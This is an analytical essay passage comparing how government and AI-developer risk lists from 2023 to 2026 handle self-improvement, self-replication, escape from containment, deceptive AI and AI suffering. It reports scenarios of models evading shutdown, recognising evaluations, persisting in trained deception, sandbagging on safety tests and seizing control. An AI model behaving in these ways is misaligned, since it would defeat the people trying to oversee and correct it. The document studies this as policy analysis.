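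The discussion paper covers self-improvement mostly in its chapter on technical progress, outside the chapter on risks. It says that AI was already helping researchers produce training data, write code and improve model designs, and that more automation might speed up AI research significantly. It concludes that very capable systems might therefore arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare. The loss-of-control section mentions self-improvement only in passing, as one field in which future agents might exceed human experts. In Good's argument and its successors, the acceleration is itself how people lose control, but the discussion paper never connects faster AI research to loss of control.

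In the introduction, the officials also emphasised that the "overarching risk" was a loss of trust in the technology, which would permanently deny people its benefits. This ranking is odd because they went on to describe a permanent and catastrophic loss of human control over the technology, which seems worse.

### "Insufficient evidence to rule out"

The Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023) concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI that people misused or failed to align or control, though many experts thought such a threat highly unlikely. The office, which advises ministers on science, had consulted more than 50 experts between April and September.

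A drafter normally asks for evidence that a risk is real, but here the office asked for evidence that it is not, which hardly anyone can supply for an event that has never happened. By the same standard, the office could have listed suffering in AI systems, because nobody can rule out conscious machines either. It probably left this out because it was writing about risks to the public, organisations and governments, and treated existential risk as a risk to humans, so harm to an AI system itself fell outside its subject.

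The "rule out" sentence drew the kind of coverage that an embarrassed drafter would fear. City AM's *No10* attributed it to the prime minister's office in a headline and said that AI could have the potential to "wipe out the human race", before reporting that officials considered this highly unlikely. Despite that risk of coverage, the sentence had gone into the executive summary, where journalists were bound to find it.

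Self-improvement and escape both appear in the body of the paper, close to their original form. One proposed route to catastrophe is a self-improving system that harms people while pursuing its goals and avoids being switched off. In another, a single company gains such a large technical lead that its model controls many key systems, which then fail. This resembles Bostrom's singleton, except that a company holds the lead and the harm comes from the systems failing. The third is overreliance, in which people become dependent on systems they don't understand.

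The capabilities that the Government Office for Science said would make catastrophe more likely included self-improvement, evading shutdown, self-replication and a model's ability to move its own code between digital locations. The office also suggested countermeasures, including tripwires that detect unintended behaviour and shut a system down, and required safety assessments such as containment. Its references on interruptible AI include a paper co-written by Stuart Armstrong, who also co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*. The office said that there were no agreed metrics for the most dangerous characteristics and that experts disagreed on whether reliable shutdown was feasible.

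### How the office chose its scenarios for 2030

The paper also contains five short scenarios for AI in 2030. The office built them from five uncertainties: what AI can do, who owns it and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and the state of international relations. It combined expert workshops with general morphological analysis, a method that looks for combinations of outcomes that could plausibly occur together. If each uncertainty had three possible outcomes, for example, there would be 3^5 = 243 combinations, and somebody would have to select which ones to use.

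The office chose difficult scenarios and left out largely benign ones. It also left out any new government interventions, so that policymakers could test their own ideas against each future. Including a scenario therefore does not mean that the office thought it probable. The five scenarios are highly capable open-source agents that take the world by surprise, mass job losses, a "Wild West" of fraud and misuse, an apparent AGI, and a future in which AI disappoints.

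In the fourth, "Advanced AI on a knife edge", a company launches a service it calls AGI. Cautious testing suggests that the system may be able to improve itself. Evaluators can't tell whether it behaves well or has recognised that it is being evaluated, and some people fear it could evade its guardrails and carry out its own training runs. Some researchers think this could set off the uncontrolled development of a superintelligence. The scenario combines Good's intelligence explosion with doubts about boxing, and it ends before anyone finds out whether the system can be contained.

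The Government Office for Science made the scenario narratives public from the start, but it did not add the fuller account it had promised "shortly" to the publication until April 2025. That account, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, acknowledges that experts developed and reviewed the scenarios quickly for the summit and might have missed evidence or perspectives. The office's later update, *AI Scenarios 2030*, says departments have used the 2023 set widely.

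### Bletchley

A press release that UKPOL reposted lists misuse, loss of control and societal harms as the summit's focus, the same three headings as the discussion paper. Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired a roundtable on 1 November titled "Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI". The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries, 1 November* records the view that current systems are "relatively easily controlled" because they need human prompting and generally fail when asked to plan over time.

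On the same day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The Declaration refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" instead of using the hosts' phrase, and warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. It singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. It does not mention self-replication or self-improvement, or use the word "existential".

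| Text (2023) | Self-replication | Models training or improving models | Control | Largest harm named | AI suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July | Yes | No | No | Weapons of mass destruction, by implication | No |
| G7 code, October | Yes | "Training other models" | No | A city, field of activity or community | No |
| UK government discussion paper, October | Yes, as an early warning sign | Mostly as faster progress | "Loss of control", one of three headings | Permanent, catastrophic loss of control | No |
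| Government Office for Science paper, October | Yes, as a way to evade shutdown | Yes, up to superintelligence | "Loss of human control and oversight" | Existential threat | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, November | No | No | "Issues of control" | "Catastrophic" harm | No |

The British hosts used stronger language in their own papers than in the Declaration they signed with others, as one would expect if the need for consensus shortens official lists. But the discussion paper was not a draft of the Declaration and had a different purpose and far more space, so the difference between them cannot show that any delegation objected to "loss of control". The Declaration's softer phrase is also broader, since it covers small failures as well as final ones. It is more surprising that "catastrophic" stayed in, given that the signatories included rival powers and that 52 Europeans had been unable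 to agree on a tentative subsection in 2019.

### What had changed since 2019

In 2018 the European drafters could write that all AI systems worked only in particular domains. By 2023 a single model could converse, write code and pass exams. The UK government noted that GPT-3.5 scored below most people on calculus questions, while GPT-4, released months later, scored at about the human median. This progress weakened the objection that general AI was very far off.

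In 2023 there was almost no direct evidence that an AI system would escape or improve itself out of control. The agents that researchers had tested could barely browse the web. AutoGPT, the best-known attempt to make a language model act on its own, frequently got stuck in a loop. A claim that it had built an app came from an unverified blog, according to the Government Office for Science.

The British officials relied openly on the standing of the people who were worried. The discussion paper says that many experts considered loss of control a real possibility, and supports this with a footnote describing Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as the two most highly cited computer scientists of all time. The footnote also cites the extinction statement and counts more than 100 AI professors among the signatories. The Government Office for Science began its section on existential risk with the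 "loud and contentious debate" and the resulting calls for governments to act. It thanked Hinton among other experts, and Bengio sat on the review panel for the discussion paper.

Respectability seems to have worked in the opposite direction from 2019, because the founders of the field had now taken up scenarios previously discussed mainly by philosophers and a few institutes. Expert opinion is some evidence, particularly where no experiment is available, so it was reasonable for officials to give it weight. They did not defer to everyone, and the Government Office for Science warned that many of those predicting AGI soon had a commercial interest in it. It is also hard to separate the effect of the new models' capabilities from that of the scientists' endorsements. The extinction statement came out less than three months after GPT-4, and the new models may have persuaded the scientists who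 then persuaded governments.

It probably mattered as much that officials wrote the British papers themselves and did not need their reviewers to endorse them. The reviewers, who included Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising inflated claims about AI, only provided comments. Nobody could threaten to withhold a signature, as Dignum and Floridi reportedly did in 2019. The Bletchley Declaration came closest to the conditions of 2019 because it needed the agreement of everyone named on it, and its wording on control is vaguer than that of either British paper.

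The events of 2023 are good evidence against a strong version of the respectability hypothesis, in which officials always leave strange-sounding risks off their lists. They don't rule out a weaker version, in which officials list such risks only after someone eminent has raised them.

### What "loss of control" kept

The new umbrella term covered most of the boxing scenario. In the early stories, an escaping AI manipulates people, exploits software and copies itself to other machines, and the discussion paper includes all three as abilities to watch for. Unlike "escape", the term also covered the gradual handover, in which no system breaks out of anything. Reclassification mostly improved the official coverage of boxing. The 2018 European draft had not mentioned it, and in July 2023 seven companies agreed to examine one component of it.

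The texts left out more of the self-improvement scenario. Only the Government Office for Science paper, which was not binding, describes it in full. The G7 code covers it in three words, and the discussion paper mostly reduces it to a remark about the pace of progress. A developer could follow every one of these texts without ever asking how quickly its models were taking over the work of building their successors.

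Suffering does not fit naturally under "loss of control". Losing control of AI may lead to a future full of suffering, but the term describes who is in charge, not what happens to anyone afterwards. People who kept full control of their AI systems could also create conscious ones and treat them badly. A drafter working through the headings of misuse, societal harm and loss of control would have no reason to think of suffering.

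The term has lasted in Britain. The House of Lords Library reports that in October 2025 the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, included autonomous AI systems that evade human control among possible future threats. He plainly felt some pressure to sound serious, since he said he would choose his words carefully, given the risk of "hype and scaremongering", and that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios".

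## 2024: an American list confined to evidenced risks and a Chinese list that was not

Nearly six months after the Bletchley summit, the US government published a draft list of twelve risks from generative AI. Loss of control was not one of them. The closest mention was of misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour, in an entry about how people and AI systems work together. By July 2024 the drafters had removed that mention from the entry and added a rule limiting the list to risks supported by evidence. Two months later a Chinese standards committee published its own list, which included the risk that AI might copy itself, seek power and try to seize control from humans.

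### What changed between April and July

In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. That October, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed NIST to write a companion for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The companion, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), has the same main title as the framework but is subtitled the Generative AI Profile. The risks in its April draft include false statements, leaks of personal data, copyright infringement, environmental damage and easier access to information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Tables of actions for organisations follow the list.

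The sixth entry, "Human-AI Configuration", covered people who distrust AI systems too much, rely on them too heavily, treat them as human, become emotionally entangled with them or misuse them. It also covered "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems". The drafters attributed the deception to programming or to "anticipated human validation", which seems to mean that a system produces whatever it expects people to approve. Neither cause requires the system to have a plan of its own.

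They explained both problems further on. Developers or users can accidentally give a model the wrong goals or rewards, and the model then fails to operate as intended. On deception, they cited an experiment in which researchers taught a model to give deceptive outputs and then could not correct it with standard safety techniques. The experiment is evidence that deception can survive attempts to remove it, but because the researchers trained the deception in deliberately, it doesn't show whether deception would arise by itself.

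NIST approved the final text on 25 July. The definition of Human-AI Configuration now covers only effects on the person, and the detailed section no longer includes the passages on wrong goals and on the experiment.

| | April 2024 draft | July 2024 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for including a risk | None in the risk sections | An existing empirical evidence base |
| Human-AI Configuration | Aversion, over-reliance, treating AI as human, emotional entanglement, misaligned goals, deceptive behaviour, human misuse | Aversion, over-reliance, treating AI as human, emotional entanglement |
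| Experiment on persistent deception | Cited | No longer cited in the risk sections |
| Weapons entry | "CBRN Information", with a description of tests on GPT-4 | "CBRN Information or Capabilities", without that description |

NIST moved part of the material on deception to its entry on false statements, which it calls "confabulation". There the July version notes that a model could falsely claim to be human, and that how far models can deceive people is an emerging area of study. The same passage includes a sentence, closely similar to one from April, about adversaries prompting a model to deceive. Under the new heading, though, deception is a kind of error, a false output that somebody believes. The July version no longer mentions that a model might go on deceiving people after its developers tried to stop it. That possibility matters most for boxing, because people who confine an AI system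 have to judge from its behaviour whether it is safe to let out.

NIST's new selection criterion limited the profile to risks with "an existing empirical evidence base" at the time of writing. It excluded, for example, "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems", though future updates might add risks. Unlike the European experts in 2019, NIST stated its rule, so readers can check whether it followed it.

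The rule fits awkwardly with the definition of risk that the drafters added to the same part of the text, which combines an event's likelihood with the severity of its consequences. By that definition, an unlikely event can still be a large risk, as the European drafters had argued in 2018. An evidence rule removes such events before anyone considers their severity. In NIST's defence, the rule directly follows a complaint that the science of AI measurement and safety is immature. A company using the list to assign staff can do little with a risk that nobody knows how to estimate.

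### The weapons entry as a test of the rule

Most of the twelve entries easily meet the standard of evidence. Lawyers have encountered many court cases invented by models, researchers have extracted personal information from models, and investigators have found images of child abuse in training data.

The weapons entry is harder to fit into a list of evidenced risks. It began with the words "In the future" and said that generative AI may make it easier for malicious actors to obtain such weapons or the knowledge behind them. NIST cited recent studies that found language models gave minimal help in planning biological attacks beyond what a search engine offers, and concluded from them that the best models at the time did not substantially raise the likelihood of an attack. It added that specialised AI tools for chemical and biological design may go further than language models, and conceded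 that some of the capabilities it had described were beyond existing tools.

Read literally, the weapons entry describes a risk that may arise in more advanced, future systems, which the rule excludes. In April, NIST described how testers got GPT-4 to provide general information on unconventional weapons, including potentially vulnerable targets and companies that could build a weapon. This was the closest thing in the entry to a positive finding. NIST left it out of the July version, in the same revision that introduced the evidence rule, and widened the entry from information about weapons to information "or capabilities".

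The simplest reading is that NIST applied the rule unevenly. But "evidence base" may only mean that people had studied a risk, whatever they found. The weapons entry would then qualify, since researchers had compared models with search engines and reported the results. That rule would also be sensible, because a study that finds little danger is still evidence of how much an organisation should worry, and NIST did recommend continued monitoring.

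Deceptive behaviour would then qualify too, because researchers had studied it in an experiment that the April draft cited. Wrongly specified goals qualify on either reading. When a model does the wrong thing because someone rewarded it for the wrong thing, that is an ordinary engineering fault, and the April draft treated it as one. Neither reading of the rule, then, produces the list that NIST published.

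A defender could make the usual argument that terrorists and their weapons already exist, while an AI system that resists its developers would be a new kind of actor. This is a fair reason to worry more about weapons, but it is about how plausible each scenario looks, and the rule NIST adopted is about evidence.

Readers outside the field may not notice the difference. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) described the profile as helping organisations with "specific known risks". A client who took that literally would conclude that AI help with weapons of mass destruction was an established danger and that deceptive AI was not. The research NIST had cited in April gave little support for that ranking. It included a laboratory demonstration that trained deception can persist, but no finding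 that models made a biological attack substantially more likely.

### Possible reasons for the narrower definition

The drafters did not connect the new definition to the new rule, and no participant is known to have given an account like Smuha's. The public comments offer a little more evidence. NIST lists about 80, including some from Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, arms manufacturers, record companies and state attorneys general. Several groups that work on catastrophic AI risk also commented, including Apollo Research, METR and the Future of Life Institute, so NIST must have known about such groups and their concerns.

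One of these groups was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024) asked NIST to split the Human-AI Configuration entry in two. One part would keep aversion, over-reliance, "inappropriate anthropomorphism" and emotional entanglement, and the other would become a thirteenth risk called Misalignment, covering wrong goals, deception, manipulation and power-seeking. NIST's final definition matches the first part almost item for item, but NIST did not add the thirteenth risk. MIRI may have supplied the wording that removed misalignment from the list, although it had asked NIST to cover misalignment more fully.

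The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because every item in MIRI's narrow half was already in the April definition. Anyone who deleted misalignment, deception and misuse from that definition would have ended up with much the same text.

The deletion of misuse suggests that the drafters were at least partly tidying up. Misuse is as ordinary a risk as any on the list, yet they removed it from the definition along with deception. They also cut a passage in the detailed section about organisations failing to notice how much of their content comes from AI. This left a coherent entry about users' attitudes and feelings. But the July version still mentioned misuse in the introduction to the risk list, and several other entries concern it. Misaligned goals had no other entry, which is why MIRI had asked for one. The decision not to create it is therefore more informative than the deletion,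 and the evidence rule is the only stated reason that would explain it.

MIRI anticipated the objection, conceding that the risks "may seem speculative" and that current systems lacked many of the capabilities that would make misalignment dangerous. The future dangers it named included systems that covertly copy themselves to less secure locations and systems that covertly improve their own capabilities, so it was explicitly asking for the escape scenario and a version of the self-improvement scenario. Its main example from existing models was the far milder problem of "sycophancy", the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For the other risks, it pointed to the leading AI developers and academics who took them seriously, much as British officials had done the year before. That appeal had been influential in Britain, but it could not satisfy a rule that required empirical evidence.

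Those who wanted misalignment on the list were not the only people with an interest in it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), for example, commented on the weapons entry. But specialist lobbying doesn't explain why the two risks were treated differently, because at least as many organised groups supported including misalignment.

The comments do not show companies pressing NIST to drop the subject either. The Software & Information Industry Association, which has nearly 400 member companies, including AI developers, asked NIST to sort the listed risks by the characteristics of trustworthy AI in the 2023 framework, such as safety and fairness (SIIA, 2024). It included Human-AI Configuration in that scheme and did not object to the entry's contents. It complained more about burden, counting over 315 actions that the draft marked as "foundational". In the final text, NIST linked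 each risk to those characteristics and renamed the section on actions "Suggested Actions". Companies may well have been glad to have one fewer category of risk to manage, but this comment is evidence of pressure over duties and costs. Other companies' submissions could show something different.

The need for consensus explains even less here than it did in Europe. In April NIST described its public working group as "consensus-driven" and reported that the group had identified the same twelve risks. By July NIST had removed both statements, and its own editorial board approved the text, so no outside member could have blocked a paragraph by threatening not to sign. The working group's focus may have mattered more. According to NIST, the group had limited itself to governance, content provenance, testing before deployment and incident disclosure, and the suggested actions mainly address those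 subjects. Of these, only testing might cover a model's goals.

The White House mandate, however, pointed towards including deception. Executive Order 14110 defined "dual-use foundation models" partly by the dangerous tasks they might perform, and it listed evading human control through deception or obfuscation alongside weapons and hacking. In both versions of the profile, NIST quoted the start of that definition, on the models' size and generality, but left out the part about dangers.

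Deception and obfuscation did appear elsewhere. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists several documents that NIST released on 26 July, including a draft from its new AI Safety Institute, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). The draft concerns intentional misuse. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights group, thought it too narrow and listed the misuses it covers: weapons, cyberattacks, abusive images, and enabling "deception and obfuscation". The executive order had used the same words, but here they refer to a person using the model to deceive. In *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), sent that September, MIRI pointed out that guidance on accidents and misalignment was still needed.

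NIST also disliked words that treat AI systems as people. In both versions it cautioned that "hallucination" does this, and in April it noted the objection that the word implies consciousness and intentional deceit. It is awkward to write about AI systems that deceive in an entry that warns users against seeing human traits in AI. The awkwardness could come from a wish to be accurate or from a fear of sounding like science fiction, and either motive would lead to the same edit.

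On balance, this case supports the respectability hypothesis better than the European case does. NIST held a strange-sounding risk to a standard that a familiar risk did not clearly meet, and it removed a reference to a deception experiment without reporting any new finding against it. The support is indirect, however, because the drafters may have considered the experiment artificial and thought that no American risk list could omit the weapons entry.

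Even the April draft covered the subject only briefly. The Center for AI Policy's *What's Missing from NIST's New Guidance on Generative AI*, which uses the April names for the risks, argued that no such list was complete without at least mentioning "takeover risk", in which AI systems permanently escape human control. It did not count the draft's phrase about misaligned goals as a mention of that risk.

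### No second edition

NIST had left room for additions as evidence accumulated, but in late June 2026 it was still distributing the July 2024 edition of the profile. That doesn't show whether the agency would have judged newer evidence on deception or loss of control sufficient. Politics may better explain the lack of an update, since President Trump revoked the executive order behind the profile in January 2025.

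In separate work on security, NIST has asked the public about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Securing AI Agents* (2026), from the Technology Policy Institute, summarises replies from March 2026. Cognition AI, which makes a programming agent, wanted developers to run agents in virtual machines. The more common "containers" isolate an agent less completely because they share the core of the host computer's operating system. This is boxing, described in the terms of security engineering. Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, raised threats from companies automating AI research internally. Both points came from outside NIST, and neither had changed the 2024 risk list by June.

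### What the Chinese committee wrote

TC260, the committee that sets China's national cybersecurity standards, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework* on 9 September 2024. It also supplied the English text, so the English wording is the committee's own. The framework divides risks into those inherent in the technology and those arising from its use. Many would be familiar to NIST, such as bias, false output, data leaks and help with hacking, but others would not, including "cognitive warfare" and countries using export restrictions to disrupt the chip supply.

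The last item in the classification is "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". Its one-sentence entry describes a risk that AI, as it develops quickly, will acquire outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek external power and attempt "to seize control from humans". The classification lists this item under ethics, beside social discrimination and changing attitudes to employment and fertility.

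The committee gave no evidence for this or for the risks listed beside it. For example, it wrote that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but mentioned no studies comparing models with search engines. In this respect TC260 was more even-handed than NIST, because it held both risks to the same standard. Its stated method was to follow trends in AI research and identify "potential dangers" as well as risks, with no threshold of proof.

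Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that TC260 added a third class of risk for wider effects on society and the environment. TC260 also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on how people use a system, how widely they use it, and how intelligent it is. It kept the warning about control. China Daily quotes the new version as saying that "it cannot be excluded" that AI might make sudden "leaps" in intelligence beyond what anyone expected, and then replicate itself, become self-aware and compete with humanity for control.

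This is more guarded than the first version, which said without qualification that there was a risk. It also matches the "rule out" standard that Britain's Government Office for Science used in 2023. But the scenario has expanded to include a sudden leap in intelligence. This is the closest either country's list comes to Good's intelligence explosion, although the quoted passage does not mention machines designing their successors or any other cause for the leap.

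Self-awareness is the most surprising item on the Chinese list, and an evidence rule like NIST's would exclude it. The European drafters of 2018 had worried about suffering in conscious machines, but TC260's warning mentions self-awareness only as one of the steps by which AI becomes a rival to people. It doesn't discuss the machines' welfare, probably because the committee was listing dangers to people, society and the state. Embarrassment can hardly be the reason, since the committee was evidently willing to write about machine minds.

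### Whose respectability

The Chinese text shows that a serious official body can put its name to a sentence about AI seizing control. TC260 did so twice, and the government drafted the second version with research organisations and leading companies, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025).

If pressure to seem respectable shaped NIST's profile, it probably came from the agency's profession more than from a national difference between American and Chinese officials. American officials elsewhere were willing to raise the subject, since the White House had put the evasion of human control into an executive order. British civil servants had written a whole scenario about an AI that might improve itself. NIST, however, is a measurement agency. Its reputation depends on not claiming more than it can measure, so being called speculative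 would hurt it more than it would hurt a ministry that plans for the future or a committee that surveys possible threats.

Listing a risk also created more work for NIST than for TC260, which may partly explain why NIST left this one out and TC260 put it in. NIST's drafters had to attach suggested actions to the risks they named, while companies complained that there were already too many. A Misalignment entry would have needed tests, and NIST had just described the science behind such tests as immature. TC260's warning is one sentence with no test or threshold, and a committee can add many sentences like that with little work.

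In China, the wish to look respectable may even have favoured including loss of control. TC260 wrote its framework to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic programme, and published it in English. By September 2024 governments had been discussing loss of control at summits for almost a year, and China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, so a list that left it out might have looked out of date to foreign readers. According to China Daily, an official at China's national computer emergency centre said that version 2.0 was in line with global trends in AI and deepened consensus on AI safety. The newsletter Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues for a more domestic motive, that the Cyberspace Administration, the regulator that arranged the first release, uses the yearly updates to keep its influence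 over AI policy.

The drafters could have had any of these motives whether or not they believed the warning. Both of TC260's editions are finished texts, so they don't show which scenarios, if any, the committee discussed and dropped. For NIST's omission, researchers can compare two versions and some 80 letters.

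## 2023–2026: how AI developers choose which risks their safety frameworks track

The leading AI developers write risk lists for themselves, whereas NIST and the Chinese standards committee wrote theirs for other organisations. The developers' lists set out which dangerous abilities they will look for in their own models and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three are voluntary, and the companies revise them often.

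All three companies have listed self-improvement in some form since 2024. They have been less consistent about replication and escape. None lists suffering in AI systems, and Anthropic keeps its research on AI welfare separate from its policy.

### What each company added and removed

| Version | Self-improvement | Replication and escape |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | No threshold of its own | Threshold that triggers stricter safeguards |
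| OpenAI, December 2023 | Part of "Model Autonomy" | Part of "Model Autonomy" |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Machine learning research | Autonomy |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Threshold for advancing AI development | "Checkpoint" that triggers more testing |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Machine learning research | Ability to work around human control |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Two thresholds | Checkpoint |
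| OpenAI, April 2025 | One of three tracked categories | Research category, without thresholds |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Threshold for "Automated R&D" | No replication threshold, but one for sabotage by misaligned systems |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, logs its changes since 2023. One of the original thresholds was for "autonomous replication and adaptation", which British officials also treated as a warning sign in 2023. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that a model with this ability, at the level it had described, did not need the stricter safeguards. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. In the same version it added a threshold for AI systems that significantly advance AI development, because such systems could speed up progress beyond the company's ability to evaluate and address the risks.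 In March 2025 it separated the ability to automate entry-level AI research from the ability to accelerate progress dramatically, and gave more detail on the safeguards for each.

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and has amended it four times since. Version 3.4, in effect from 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. In November Anthropic was considering another update, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

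OpenAI has published fewer versions of its framework. The first, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, explicitly included existential risk in its definition of catastrophic risk. The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* split Model Autonomy into three parts and made self-improvement a main category. It moved replication to a lower tier, along with the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. It also demoted nuclear and radiological weapons and dropped persuasion. Its definition of severe harm is based on the number of casualties and the amount of financial damage. The definition doesn't mention existential risk, though an event that killed everyone would meet it.

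In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were reaching or approaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It was still applying the existing thresholds on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the most serious level for cybersecurity.

Google DeepMind's original autonomy threshold described a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself. The company dropped the autonomy domain in its February 2025 version and added levels for "instrumental reasoning", which concern whether a model could undermine human control. It added harmful manipulation in the third version, in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion.

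### OpenAI's five criteria

The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework is the most useful for comparing explanations, because OpenAI stated its selection criteria and explained several of its decisions. It tracks an ability if the resulting risk is:

1. **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal route by which frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
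3. **Severe.** The harm could reach thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could cause the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with that kind of attacker, using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

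A risk has to meet all five criteria. OpenAI then tests models for the ability and sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Abilities that fail the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm can become "Research Categories". For these, OpenAI promises to work on better tests and "threat models", which are accounts of how the harm would happen. OpenAI says a similar framework from Meta helped inform the criteria.

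These rules differ sharply from the one NIST had adopted nine months earlier, which called for an existing base of empirical evidence. OpenAI's first criterion requires a causal story, which can be entirely theoretical, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that safeguards may be necessary against harms "that have never been realized". The fourth criterion excludes harms that people can already cause by other means. A company worried mainly about sounding speculative probably wouldn't require risks to be new.

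### The three scenarios under the criteria

The table below applies OpenAI's definitions to the three early scenarios, treating self-improvement as AI research automation, its current form. Some entries are inferences, because OpenAI did not publish a score for each risk and has never said why it left out suffering.

| Criterion | AI research automation | Replication and escape | Suffering in AI systems |
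|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes, but the route to mass harm is vague | Only if AI systems can suffer |
| Measurable | Yes, for research skills and speed | Yes, for many of the skills involved | No |
| Severe | Yes, through harms that follow from it | Doubtful, once hacking and weapons are excluded | No, because the definition covers people and money |
| Net new | Yes | Yes, though simple computer worms already copy themselves | Yes |
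| Instantaneous or irremediable | Possibly irremediable | Possibly irremediable | Yes, if it occurs |
| OpenAI's decision | Tracked | Research category | Not listed |

OpenAI made self-improvement a tracked category because it could measure the risk. It justified the new category by calling self-improvement a distinct, plausible, net new and potentially irremediable risk. The intelligence explosion Good described in 1965 fits that description equally well, but no one can test for it. OpenAI instead defined the risk as research automation, which a developer can measure by testing whether a model writes good research code and observing how fast its own models are improving.

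It is less certain that the tests "closely track" severe harm, which the second criterion requires. AI research doesn't directly hurt anybody, so any harm would come from what the resulting systems did. OpenAI described the danger as a "hard-to-track" acceleration, even though self-improvement is a tracked category. When it announced the new version, OpenAI said tracked categories have "mature evaluations", which seems generous for self-improvement.

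Tests for replication had been available since 2023, but OpenAI said it placed replication in the lower tier because the threat models were not mature enough. OpenAI's definition also makes severity hard to establish, because a replicating model has to cause severe harm without using abilities from the tracked categories. If an escaped model attacks a power grid, the harm counts under cybersecurity, and if it helps someone release a pathogen, the harm counts under biology. A model that survives, gathers money and breaks the law would therefore have to kill thousands of people by some other means.

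This reasonably avoids counting the same harm twice. But in the boxing scenario, escape matters because people can no longer stop the system, whatever harm it goes on to cause. Dividing the harms by subject makes escape look less serious than it would if OpenAI considered them together.

OpenAI kept parts of the boxing scenario elsewhere. In the cybersecurity category, it warned that a model might get round sandboxing or monitoring, which would compromise OpenAI's ability to track and reduce every other risk. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity therefore needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. Two further research categories cover models that deliberately do badly on safety tests and models that undermine their safeguards. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, describes cutting the company's training systems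 off from the internet and having teams of its strongest models try to break out. Boxing gets more practical attention as a safeguard than it would from a mention on a list of risks.

Suffering in AI systems doesn't meet OpenAI's severity criterion, which counts only injured or dead people and economic damage. If OpenAI changed the definition to include AI systems, the scenario would still fail the second criterion, measurability, because no accepted test shows whether a model suffers. Vast suffering among people would be severe enough, but it doesn't correspond to any one ability that a developer could test, because it would depend on who controlled the AI and what they wanted.

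OpenAI's definition of severity covers only harm to people, so it would exclude suffering in AI systems even if everyone at the company took the subject seriously. OpenAI may also have chosen that definition because anything else would have seemed eccentric. The framework is not evidence either way, because most safety rules in any industry also count only harm to people.

### Persuasion and nuclear weapons

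OpenAI also applied the criteria to two less speculative risks. One was persuasion, which its December 2023 framework tracked, reserving the Critical level for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI removed the category in 2025, arguing that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole and that persuasion did not fit the criteria. It said it would keep addressing persuasion through its usage rules and misuse investigations.

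OpenAI did not say which criteria persuasion failed, beyond mentioning its definition of severe harm. Measurability is unlikely to have been the main problem, because researchers can ask people for their opinions before and after they talk to a model. Persuasion could plausibly fail the third, fourth and fifth criteria, because it is difficult to attribute thousands of deaths to propaganda, which existed long before 2021 and usually works slowly. Each failure is open to argument, though. For example, a model that could convince almost anyone of almost anything would surely be new.

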